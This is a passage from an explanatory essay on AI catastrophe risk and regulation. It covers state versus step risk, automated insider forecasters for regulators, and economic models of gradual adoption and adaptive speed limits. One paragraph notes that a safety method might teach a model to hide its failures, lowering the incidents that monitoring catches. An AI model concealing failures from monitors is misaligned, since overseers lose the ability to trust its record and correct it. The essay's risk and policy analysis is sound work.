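Faster replacement is more dangerous per year but safer over the whole sequence, because developers retire many flawed models before the flaws cause harm. If every model stayed in use for many years, nearly all the flaws would have time to cause a catastrophe, so the risk would approach 5 percent per model at any replacement speed and behave like pure step risk. The kind of risk that caused an incident therefore can't be inferred from when it occurs. In this example, testing that found flaws before release would help in every case.

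The experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but this also doesn't show whether the risk is a state risk or a step risk. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. The scenarios therefore differ in the level of technology as well as the speed of progress. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This argument, that safety measures fall behind, could apply to both kinds of risk.

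Evaluations have not yet produced the missing numbers. The AI Futures Project notes that a recent risk report by the evaluation group METR, to which many companies contributed information, contains no quantitative risk estimates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

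*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build AI forecasters with read-only access to each laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that current and planned research continued.

Such forecasts would show regulators how the risk is spread over time as well as its total. If the forecasters also estimated the risk with development halted and existing models still running, the difference would estimate step risk. For example, if the six-month risk were 3 percent with development and 1 percent without it, about two thirds of the risk would come from the steps. These estimates would still be judgments that nobody could check against past catastrophes.

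The same problem affects estimates of how much safety research helps. As Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the hazard. A laboratory can count how often its monitoring catches bad behavior, but a new method that halves the number of incidents halves the hazard only if catastrophes become rarer in the same proportion. A method that taught a model to hide its failures would also reduce the count.

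### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Some economists study how quickly to adopt a technology while people are still finding out how harmful it is. The best pace depends heavily on where that information comes from.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a society that learns about a technology's harms as time passes, whether or not people use it widely. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, because early caution preserves the chance to avoid harm that would be hard to reverse. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

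Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Under this assumption, people learn nothing about the harms by delaying adoption, and adopting earlier can be better because it reveals problems sooner. The argument is stronger if people can withdraw the technology after finding that it is harmful.

A small example shows how an absorbing state limits this second argument. Suppose AI is equally likely to be good, producing 1 unit of benefit a year, or harmful, doing 3 units of harm a year. Adopting it permanently has a negative expected value. But a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal which it is. The trial does 0.1 units of net harm on average, and at a discount rate of 5 percent it gives a 50 percent chance of future benefits worth about 19 units. If people can undo the harm, the trial is clearly worthwhile.

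Now suppose that a harmful AI might cause extinction during the trial, and that the future without AI is worth 100 units. The trial is worth running only if a harmful AI would have less than about a 19 percent chance of causing extinction. If the future is worth 10,000 units, the limit is about 0.2 percent. Learning by use is therefore a good reason to deploy an AI whose failures people can survive, but a much weaker reason if its first serious failure could cause extinction.

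*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad, and it cannot scale it back. The regulator and the firm both learn as the scale grows and as time passes, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm also cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

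They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given only its own information, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may go slower without penalty. The regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives, so if a side effect could take two years to appear, the limit might stay low for two years, even if the first tests went well.

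Suppose society would gain 1 unit if the technology is good and lose 1 if it is bad, while the firm would gain 1 or lose only 0.2. Society should want to go ahead if the probability of danger is below 50 percent, but the firm would go ahead if it is below 83 percent. If the firm voluntarily stays below the limit, it either has strong private evidence of danger or sees value in waiting for more evidence. Society benefits from the firm's caution in both cases.

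Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the biases of this kind it might have. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Both results still hold if people can make a bad technology good over time, for instance through safety research, provided that this gets no easier at larger scales.

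The guarantee holds despite the regulator's ignorance about the firm, but to set the limit, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is bad and an assumption about how evidence will arrive. The model also treats harm as a loss in each period that grows with scale, while learning and regulation continue. For a catastrophe that ends both, the regulator would have to include the loss of the whole future when setting the limit, and so would need to estimate the hazard before seeing the evidence that might reveal it.
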